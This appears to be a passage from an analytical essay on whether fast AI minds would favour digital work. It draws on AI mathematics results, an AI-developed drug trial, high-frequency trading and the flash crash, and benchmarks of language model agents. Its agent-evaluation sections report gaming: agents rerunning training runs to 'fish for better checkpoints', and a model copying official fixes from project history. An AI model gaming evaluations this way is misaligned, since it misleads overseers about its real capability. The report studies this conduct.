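The human steps took longer than the proof checking. OpenAI consulted outside experts about how to release the result and published it on 26 October, a week after the Lean version was ready. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as raw research data that people still have to turn into scientific understanding.

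The same announcement included a result about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Lean had checked the mathematics, but 杨 reports that this result went to a group of experts, including a Nobel laureate in physics, for review. Although this work was also digital, the speed of checking it depended on human reviewers.

Other mathematical results were quick or cheap to produce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a model solved ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of computing, then wrote a Lean version of each proof. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that about 10,000 of its agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and proved that their solutions can break down in finite time. OpenAI announced this result on a call with reporters and had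 not published the proof. Its figures amount to about a century of agent work in less than four days. Such speed comes mostly from running many agents at once, which is easy when none of them needs a laboratory.

Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with the help of generative AI, is on a much slower schedule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the start of its large late-stage (Phase III) trial on 7 July, and the first patient received a dose about two months later. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), doctors at 47 Chinese centres will recruit 320 patients, and the main measure is how quickly the patients' lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine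 (2026) calls it the world's first Phase III trial of a drug developed with generative AI.

At *s* = 1,000, those 52 weeks would last about a thousand subjective years. The trial already treats many patients at once, and treating them one at a time would take 320 years. Better thinking beforehand might produce a drug more likely to work, and might also find an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that predicts how the lungs will decline. But researchers would first have to compare that sign with the real decline in patients, which would also take a year.

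The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the fields, because a checked proof is a finished product while a new molecule is closer to a conjecture. It also uses two extreme cases, but it still supports the claim that fast minds gain most in digital work. It can't show that agents would choose such work, because people chose both projects.

### What training explains

AI systems may be good at mathematics because their attempts can be checked quickly during training, regardless of how long they wait while working. Developers train reasoning models partly by trial and error, so slow checks delay training. Suppose a model needs a million practice attempts and its developer can run 1,000 at a time. If each attempt takes an hour of human-equivalent thought at *s* = 1,000 and a ten-second check, the training takes just under four hours. Replacing the ten-second check with a week-long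 test would extend the training to 19 years.

Developers therefore have a strong reason to train models on tasks with quick automatic checks, and the models become better at those tasks. An agent trained this way would be better at them even if it had no interest in avoiding delays.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts feedback in mathematics and program search with feedback in biomedicine. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, often as soon as a model produces it. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question, so an agent has to learn from late, sparse and noisy results. Quick checks make a field both easier to train on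 and faster to work in, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

An OpenAI model earlier disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI emphasised that it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, so a developer doesn't need to build a specialist model to get such results. But general-purpose models usually practise on mathematics and code too, which could still explain why they do so well in those areas.

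An experiment could separate the effects by changing the delay and keeping the task the same. Researchers could give an agent mathematics problems with a checker that returns a result after either ten seconds or an hour. If the agent's skill comes from training, it should succeed about as often per attempt in both cases. But at *s* = 1,000, the slow checker would cut the number of attempts from about 6,350 a day to 24.

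To test preference, researchers could let the agent choose between two similar problems with equal rewards, one with the fast checker and one with the slow one. An agent that wanted to use its time well should choose the fast checker if it had to wait idly for results, but should care much less if it could work on something else in the meantime. If it still chose mathematics over biology when the delays were equal, something other than speed, such as its training, would have to explain the choice.

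## High-frequency trading as a precedent

Financial markets already have agents that act far faster than people. In high-frequency trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other assets within microseconds (millionths of a second), and no person takes part in individual trades. In the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). The change since then is some evidence of how firms, exchanges and regulators respond when machines begin to outpace them.

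### How a fast trade happens

For each asset, most exchanges keep an electronic list of offers to buy and sell, called a limit order book. When a new order matches an offer on the list, the exchange makes the trade. If several offers have the same price, the oldest goes first. A computer called the matching engine handles the messages about each asset one at a time.

A typical high-frequency trade has four steps:

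1. People and slower programs study past data and write a rule, such as buying a certain fund whenever a related future rises by a set amount.
2. A price change reaches the firm's computer, which often stands in the same data centre as the exchange's.
3. The rule fires, and the computer sends an order to buy, sell or cancel.
4. The exchange replies that the order succeeded or failed.

Nearly all the analysis happens in the first step, hours or months before the trade. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's book *Trading at the speed of light* draws on more than 300 interviews with traders, their suppliers, exchange staff and regulators. Delcey's (2023) review, *Donald MacKenzie, Trading at the Speed of Light*, explains that the programs use basic market signals and that profits depend largely on speed. Another review, PERC's *Trading at the Speed of Light*, mentions chips that can act without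 involving a computer's central processor.

At the London Stock Exchange in 2015, the fastest response to an update arrived about 29 microseconds after the exchange sent it. A mind at *s* = 1,000 would experience that as 0.029 seconds, much less than a human reaction time. To think for ten subjective seconds in that time, it would need a speed ratio of about 345,000. Even a very fast general-purpose mind would have to rely on rules it had prepared earlier to compete in this market.

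### Latency arbitrage

Latency arbitrage means profiting from a public price change by acting on it before others do. Suppose a firm offers to sell shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for $100.00 each. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, which makes the shares worth $100.05. The firm tries to cancel its outdated offer while its rivals try to buy at the old price. If the exchange's matching engine processes the cancellation first, the firm avoids a loss of five cents per share. If it processes a rival's order first, the rival gains that amount at the firm's expense.

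Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute the race for speed to the design of exchanges. Because the matching engine processes messages one at a time, somebody profits even when every firm sees the news at the same moment and reacts equally fast. If six such firms react, one trying to cancel its offer and five trying to buy at the old price, the firm that made the offer loses five times out of six. Firms that make offers charge more to cover these losses, so ordinary investors help pay for the race.

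Tiny gains in speed are valuable because the first firm to act on a signal takes the whole profit. A firm one microsecond faster than its rivals could win every such race, but if every firm makes the same investment in speed, none gains an advantage. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median arbitrage opportunity that Budish and colleagues studied lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while its profitability stayed the same. They estimated that one type of trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year.

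### Measuring the races

Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so researchers can see the winning order in a race but can't tell who lost or even that there was a race. Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which Britain's financial regulator had the power to demand. The records covered 350 large companies over 43 trading days from August to October 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timed each message to the microsecond.

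They counted a group of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- The messages were all attempts to take an offer, or a mixture of attempts to take and to cancel one.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second participant's message arrived too soon to be a response to the first.

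For the last condition, they added the exchange's processing time, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction time of 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds, since a longer gap would give the second participant time to see other news.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Races per day in the average FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
| Time these races took up per share per day | 0.043 seconds |
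| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume in races | 22% |
| Most common gap between winner and first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Average profit per race | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |

Some races were so close that chance decided them. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but got through the exchange's internal systems sooner. In about a fifth of races, the winner's trade showed a loss one second later.

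Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, and that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. It ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race was defined. The study is strong evidence that races were common in London in 2015, but its reaction times are probably out of date.

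### Buildings, towers and cables

S&P 500 futures prices on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange often move a fraction of a second before the prices of the underlying shares. Firms therefore compete to carry the Chicago prices to the New Jersey data centres where many of those shares trade. A Cato Institute review of MacKenzie's book gives the time a signal took.

| Link | Time | Excess over the light-speed limit |
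| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2010 | 8 milliseconds | 4,060 microseconds |
| Spread Networks' direct fibre-optic cable, 2010 | 6.65 milliseconds | 2,710 microseconds |
| Later fibre-optic cable | 5.79 milliseconds | 1,850 microseconds |
| Microwave, 2016 | 3.98 milliseconds | 40 microseconds |
| Light in a vacuum | 3.94 milliseconds | 0 |

Glass slows light to about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, while microwaves travel through air at nearly full speed. MacKenzie reported in the London Review of Books (2019) that companies had built at least 17 competing microwave links between the two places since 2010. According to PERC, one builder, Alex Pilosov, once used antennas on a van parked outside a bowling alley. By 2014, firms had begun to send market data across New Jersey by laser (MacKenzie, *Be grateful for drizzle*, 2014).

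The remaining 40 microseconds matter because in about half of the London races the winner beat the first loser by 46 microseconds or less. A signal takes 5 microseconds to travel about a kilometre through fibre, so firms pay for space inside the exchange's data centre, where the best positions are scarce. MacKenzie found that people who control certain radio frequencies, tower sites and spots on data-centre roofs can profit from them.

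Exchanges redesigned their own systems too. At the London exchange, separate computers called gateways check and translate each message before passing it to the matching engine. This minimizes the engine's work, which can't be divided up for any one asset.

### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose to end the race with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction in which every trade in the asset happens at a single price.

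Suppose the fund's value jumps to $100.05 early in such a period. The firm offering it at $100.00 has time to cancel its offer. If it doesn't, several rivals will want to buy in the same auction, and competition between them will push the price towards $100.05. A firm with a 10-microsecond advantage benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the period, which is one ten-thousandth of its length.

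The design may have its own drawbacks. Eibelshaeuser and Smetak show in a mathematical model that traders who supply offers can charge more than their costs in a batch auction, even under perfect competition. They also find that the problem goes away with a small change that lets traders make an order conditional on how far demand exceeds supply.

Budish and colleagues expected batching to make small, sudden crashes less likely as well. In *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, Jagannathan tested a similar idea by matching the same sequence of orders in auctions held at different intervals. Trades and prices hardly changed with one second between auctions, but crashes became much less severe with one minute. So an interval long enough to stop a race between machines may be far too short to stop a crash. The test can't show how traders would change their orders under the new rules. Jagannathan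 notes that exchanges have largely not adopted the idea. One likely reason is that some firms and exchanges profit from the race.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The collapse began in the E-mini, an S&P 500 futures contract that trades only electronically. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it.

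At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Volume is often a reasonable sign of how much selling a market can absorb, but that afternoon it was misleading because high-frequency traders were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In response to that volume, a 9 per cent rule would sell about 2,400 contracts, 12 times as many as those traders had absorbed.

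By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent, and offers to buy had dropped to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4 per cent. Individual shares and funds took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40.

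Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded most often while keeping their holdings small. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of the selling. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts into the falling market. Yet the statistical relationship between their holdings and the price didn't change significantly during the fall, but it did for slower market makers. The fast programs seem to have kept following their usual rules when those rules no longer worked well.

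It is less clear whether high-frequency traders made the crash worse. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders hadn't caused the crash but had exacerbated it. The published version makes the narrower claim that the traders' behaviour stayed the same. That claim is safer because nobody can tell from trading records how far the price would have fallen without them.

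### Trading pauses

The five-second pause was designed to interrupt a chain reaction of automatic sales. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If the exchange's software finds that such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a per cent, it stops all trades, though traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. The exchange then sets a new starting price by auction, as it does each morning.

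Few people could assess a crash in five seconds, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting buy orders accumulate before anyone could sell again. A mind at *s* = 1,000 would have had 83 subjective minutes to reconsider, but the programs in the market weren't built to use the time that way. Kirilenko and colleagues used this episode to argue for more short pauses rather than taxes or limits on fast trading. A single recovery after a pause is suggestive evidence at best, because the selling might have run out anyway.

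Other pauses are long enough for people to act. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for US investors, explains that trading in a single stock stops for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds. The band depends on the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent, unless the fall comes at or after 3:25 p.m. A 20 per cent fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

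FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* says that the five-minute pause gives buyers and sellers time to assess the situation, and that the exchange can extend it if orders remain badly unbalanced. The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, during the Covid-19 sell-off. Fidelity warns that a price may jump when trading resumes. A pause can give people time to correct a malfunction, but anyone with a good reason to sell will still have it afterwards.

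### How well the precedent fits

The speed race shows that thinking faster can be worthwhile just to beat a rival, a reason that the earlier limits on speed-up leave out. Cutting 5 microseconds from a 4-millisecond trip shortens it by only about 0.1 per cent, which matters a great deal to a firm that wants the data before a rival but hardly at all to one that just wants it sooner. Two fast minds racing to patent the same drug might likewise spend heavily to finish a year-long trial one day earlier, although patients would get the drug at almost the same time.

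The leading firms race against one another, but slower participants still lose money. In the London data, the six most successful firms took about 80 per cent of the offers taken in races, while participants outside the six had made about 58 per cent of those offers. A contest between fast agents may therefore leave people worse off even if they never try to compete in it.

Trading firms' move towards data centres is a weaker guide to where fast minds would choose to work. The firms moved because their signals take milliseconds to travel and the fastest firm takes all the profit. A mind that put its computer next to a biology laboratory would save a few microseconds on a culture that takes a week to grow. The trading programs also didn't choose digital work over physical work, because people built them for one job.

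The flash crash is better evidence that fast agents can cause trouble before people can respond, though only part of it was that fast. The fall lasted 13 minutes, in principle long enough for a person to switch off the selling program, but nobody could have followed the trading during the 14 seconds in which 27,000 contracts changed hands. The remedy may also be hard to copy. All E-mini trading passes through one exchange, whose software can stop every trade at once. Agents that write code or send messages across the internet have no equivalent central system, so pausing them would require some other point of control.

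High-frequency trading doesn't test whether fast minds would deliberate at length, because it leaves almost no time to think. An order's result typically comes back in about 150 microseconds, which is 0.15 subjective seconds for a mind at *s* = 1,000. The same mind would wait 19 subjective years for the cell culture.

Deliberation would also be extremely expensive. If a 10-microsecond delay loses a £2 profit, delay costs £200,000 a second. Suppose more thought could add at most £2 to a trade, and one subjective second would add 63 per cent of that. Under the stopping rule for deliberation, a mind should act at once unless its speed ratio is above 100,000. Preparing a response to every likely signal therefore makes more sense here than during a week-long cell culture. People at trading firms think at length about the rules their programs will follow, but they do it at human speed, before the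 race begins.

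## Whether current language model agents act as if thought were cheap

Unlike a trading program, a language model agent can reason afresh before every action. The time and compute this reasoning takes, compared with acting and waiting, vary greatly between the jobs that agents now do.

### Slow in a game, fast in a greenhouse

In live games, agents act more slowly than the game moves. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests several models in a shooting game that keeps running while they decide what to do. The game advances one step every 250 or 40 milliseconds, depending on the version, and a character stands still until its model sends an action. Even with its extended reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro typically took 3.2 seconds per action, during which the faster version advances 81 steps.

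In one game level, four characters run by the same model collect coins while turrets shoot at them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.78 out of 1 when the game paused for each decision, 0.13 at 250 milliseconds and 0.04 at 40. A simple rule-based bot, which reacts almost instantly, scored about 0.34 at every speed. Wang and colleagues also gave the model a memory and several reasoning steps per action, which raised its decision time to 5.9 seconds. These additions improved its play when the game paused, barely helped at 250 milliseconds and made it worse at 40.

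*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found a similar collapse in the arcade games Frogger and Snake. The game moved on each time the model had written a set number of tokens. A small model had trained on versions of the games that waited for it. At the highest time pressure, 50 tokens per move, it lost at least 97 per cent of its reward.

The same kind of model is fast compared with a laboratory. Three seconds of thought hardly matter when a cell culture takes a week, and the thought usually costs less than the experiment too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, prices Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A $1,000 materials experiment therefore costs as much as 25 million written tokens. One copy of the model would need almost six days to write them at 50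 tokens per second.

Customers can also pay twice the price per token for 2.5 times the speed, whereas Hanson expected fast minds to pay the same for each thought as slow ones. The higher price may be worth paying while a person watches the screen, but not during a week-long experiment.

In software, thinking often costs more than testing, because an agent can usually run a test within seconds for almost nothing. The agent's own speed also matters more when feedback is this fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that treated thought as cheap everywhere would lose live games and waste money on easy programming tasks. Treating thought as cheap is right mainly where results are slow, expensive or impossible to undo.

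### A simulated year in four greenhouses

Ding and Feng (2026), in *SlowLab*, tested agents in that last situation. An agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year and tries to find the most profitable way to grow a crop:

1. On day 0, it chooses which compartments to plant and sets six conditions for each crop, including day and night temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of extra light.
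2. As the crops grow, it can move the clock forward, read sensors, plant an empty compartment or destroy a crop. It can't change a growing crop's conditions.
3. A crop's profit becomes known only when it finishes, after 180 days. The last planting date is day 183, so each compartment has room for two crops.
4. After day 365, the agent recommends one set of conditions. The simulator scores it by its average profit in three other years' weather.

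Ding and Feng tested three low-cost models as agents: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They used 48 sites that the agents had not seen, each with its own crop variety, building and prices. They fixed the models, sample size and statistical tests before the study began. After the day-0 plan, each campaign split into two versions, one where the agent could read sensors during the season and one where it saw only the totals for finished crops.

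The agents' main competitor was a Bayesian optimisation program with the same compartments and number of trials. It started from a standard grower's setting, which the agents weren't given. The table shows average profit in euros per square metre.

| | Starting point | After a year, with totals only | After a year, with sensor readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 34.34 | 33.62 |
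| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 30.38 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 29.24 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.31 | 28.02 |

With sensor readings, the agents finished 4.0 to 5.6 euros below the optimiser and close to the standard setting, which requires no experiments. About 70 per cent of DeepSeek's gap came from its worse starting point. GLM started only a euro behind, and three-quarters of its gap came from learning less during the year.

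The optimiser's advantage came largely from prior information about greenhouses. Besides the standard setting, it had a statistical model fitted to 788 earlier simulated crops. In a pilot on eight other sites, a plain Bayesian optimiser without this information finished 7.3 euros below the standard setting, a worse result than any of the three agents had in the main study. SlowLab therefore shows that general-purpose agents perform well below a specialised optimiser, but it does not show that they plan worse than optimisers in general.

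The agents ran the greenhouses in two batches. In 94 to 100 per cent of the campaigns with sensor readings, depending on the model, the agent planted nothing new until the first crops had finished. Before then it read a sensor only six to eight times on average, although the sensors took a measurement every five minutes. So the mid-season measurements never changed what it planted, and an agent stopped a crop early in only one of 288 such campaigns.

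Batches suit slow feedback, but in one campaign that Ding and Feng describe step by step, DeepSeek made the mistake of leaving equipment unused. It grew two crops under identical conditions and left the other two compartments empty for half a year. It then tried a high-input and a low-input crop, lost 15.58 euros per square metre on the first and earned 8.79 on the second, and recommended its original conditions. The compartments had room for eight crops, but DeepSeek grew four and tested only three sets of conditions.

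The agents' poor results are more likely due to where they started and which conditions they chose to test than to ignoring the sensors or misreading their data. Ignoring the sensors probably made little difference, since the optimiser did no better when it used the readings to choose its mid-season plantings than when it saw only the final totals. The agents' conclusions weren't the main problem either, since the recommendations were not significantly better when Ding and Feng had other models and the optimiser's own procedure reinterpret the agents' final data.

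The agents did very little thinking. Each made 61 to 84 model calls for a pair of simulated years, at a total cost of 5 to 8 cents, although the software allowed 200. But the software also limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off. A stronger model allowed to reason at greater length might do much better. The size of the gap also depends on the simulator, which had failed an earlier accuracy check on temperature and humidity. When Ding and Feng increased the heat flow through the side walls, the gap fell to about two euros for DeepSeek and disappeared for MiMo.

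### From overthinking to effort settings

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) worried that agents thought too much. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, they studied about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, score each attempt from 0 to 10 without being told whether it had succeeded. A high score meant that the agent relied more on its own reasoning than on feedback from the computer. Four human experts scored 20 of the attempts, and their scores agreed well with the model's.

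The scoring covered three habits. Some agents kept planning and hardly acted, some issued several commands at once without waiting to see whether the first had worked, and some gave up or declared success without running a test.

Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, and the others 2.2. Among the reasoning models, a score one point higher went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. This doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, since the smallest models had some of the highest scores and may simply have struggled to understand the feedback.

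"Overthinking" is also a slightly misleading name. OpenAI's o1 scored higher for overthinking at low reasoning effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43), so the score measures inattention to feedback more than the amount of thought. o1 fixed 29.1 per cent of the problems at high effort and 21.0 per cent at low effort, but high effort cost $1,400 instead of $400. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3 per cent for $800.

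Later models tend to both think more and act more. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort settings in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve at every setting, raising the effort from low to extra high increased average model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the extra activity was checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

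Sun and colleagues found that the effort setting works like a fixed multiplier. On tasks that every setting could solve, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, whereas an agent that weighed the value of further thought would stop early on easy tasks. Switching reasoning off could also waste money, because the agent then took many more actions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

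Agents solved more tasks overall at higher effort, though partly by taking a shortcut. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 75 per cent of software tasks, compared with 16 per cent at low effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77 to 59 per cent.

A better policy was to start at the lowest effort setting and raise it only after an attempt failed a check. This matched or beat the highest setting on every benchmark, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. It works because software checks are quick. In a greenhouse, the agent wouldn't see a failed check for six months, so it should use its highest effort before planting anything.

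### Research with thousands of dollars of experiments

Agents devoted far more resources to experiments in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a better way of training a language model. The test compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

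GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, adjusted for how much its own method slowed training. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both agents used some of their chip time to repeat nearly identical training runs, so that chance would eventually make a useless method look good. Claude Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeating a run is useful when the agent averages the results, because the repeats show how much the results vary. Picking the best result deliberately exploits the optimizer's curse, and the agent learns nothing about which idea works.

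Newer models did better, but the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the same but gave up after several experiments went badly. The two models scored below the original method, so they had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a November round, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82 per cent. But none of the six models in that round met the standard for an employee on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

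In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work. Relying on a first attempt is the clearest departure from how an agent should act when thought is cheap. A second draft requires no laboratory, delivery or reply from a person, and the tokens to write it cost far less than a human researcher's time.

### Whether explicit metareasoning helps

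If agents don't allocate their thinking well by themselves, a separate process might do it for them. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built such a system at Meta. "Workers", which are language models or coding agents, do the task, and a controller decides what they should do next. The controller repeats a cycle:

1. It updates a short summary of what the workers have established.
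2. It proposes several possible next steps, without considering how much of the budget is left.
3. It judges which step is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
4. It sends the chosen step to one or more workers with the earlier results they need, or stops and submits an answer.

The third step is an informal version of Russell and Wefald's value of computation. The controller makes a judgment in words rather than calculating an expected gain. Its own model calls count towards the budget, so the more it uses to deliberate, the fewer are left for acting.

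On ProgramBench, which asks agents to reconstruct whole programs, the system passed 71.5 per cent of tests with GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 58.0 per cent. A simpler controller with the same workers and budget, but only one model call per decision, passed 63.7 per cent, so the more elaborate control accounted for a little over half of the advantage over Codex. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system only narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Code, by 67.2 to 65.5 per cent. On three other benchmarks, covering proofs, abstract puzzles and long reasoning problems, the system beat the simpler controller by about 4 points on average.

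As Dahal and colleagues allowed more calls, the full system kept improving after the simpler controller had stopped. When calls were scarce, the full system's overhead could make it worse. Explicit metareasoning therefore seems most useful when plenty of computation is available. The comparison is limited because systems that make the same number of calls can use different amounts of computation, and because the full system changes the agent's memory as well as its decisions. All four benchmarks are also digital, so they don't show whether a controller would plan a year in a greenhouse any better.

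### Predicted and observed behaviour

The table compares what an agent should do when thought is cheap and results are slow with what agents have done in tests.

| Predicted behaviour | Observed behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Thinks longest where trials are slow or expensive | Rarely. The effort setting multiplies spending on easy and hard tasks alike, and the greenhouse agents spent a few cents on a year's decisions. |
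| Runs the most informative experiment first | Rarely. In LabBench, no agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. |
| Fills each round with useful trials | Partly. The greenhouse agents worked in rounds but left compartments empty. |
| Works ahead while it waits | Only with special software. Guessing moves in advance let GPT-5 play chess in about a fifth less time. |
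| Checks before an irreversible act | Often, if something warns it. The newest models always opened a second flight reservation when the search tool counted one. |
| Asks people about what matters | Slightly. In Ask2Decide, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52 per cent of the important facts and 41 per cent of the irrelevant look-alikes. |
| Revises its work before submitting it | Rarely. In Epoch AI's research tasks, models relied on their first attempts. |

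One possible explanation is that the models aren't capable enough yet. SlowLab tested only low-cost models, and stronger ones can work with very few actions. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. But each action in these puzzles returns its result at once, so the test doesn't require planning around a wait. In LabBench, a one-sentence hint corrected the same model's choice of experiment, so a lack of capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

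Training may explain more. Developers favour practice tasks whose results can be checked quickly, so agents have little chance to learn when a long wait justifies more thought. Agents do well on tasks that can be checked quickly. For example, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible on one chip, in which Claude Fable 5 beat the previous record.

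The best evidence that training matters comes from the opposite situation, where thinking is too slow. Schneider and colleagues trained the same small model in different ways and tested it on Snake at 50 tokens per move. It scored 0.02 out of 1 after training on games that waited for its move, and 0.55 after training on games that kept moving. The score rose to 0.85 when they increased the speed gradually during training and showed the model each new position while it was still reasoning. The model's size never changed, so a lack of basic capability can't explain the original score. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment with long waits for feedback.

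The software around a model can also hide what the model can do. When a test's official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, the model scored 13.3 per cent on a set of ARC tasks. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), keeping the reasoning and summarising old steps instead of dropping them raised the score to 38.3 per cent and cut the model's output to a sixth. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) similarly found that giving o1 a built-in format for calling tools more than halved its overthinking score and raised its success rate from 29.1 to 47.7 per cent.

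Turn-based software is the most direct cause of idleness. Most agents read, think, act and then stop until the result comes back, so they can't think during the wait even when it would be useful. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction without retraining the models. Their software runs several streams of reasoning at once, each with access to the others' work, and new information can arrive in the middle of a thought. Existing Qwen models could use it to follow live video, play video games and monitor a computer. The models were less reliable when they had to design their own streams.

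But idle software can't explain the empty greenhouses. SlowLab's clock moves only when the agent advances it, so an agent could have moved ahead ten days at a time, reconsidered its plan at each stop and planted the spare compartments in March. Habits from training, together with the limits on reasoning, are therefore the more likely cause. A developer could test this by training an agent on simulated campaigns, since a simulated year takes less than a year to run and Ding and Feng's whole study cost $18.70 in model fees.
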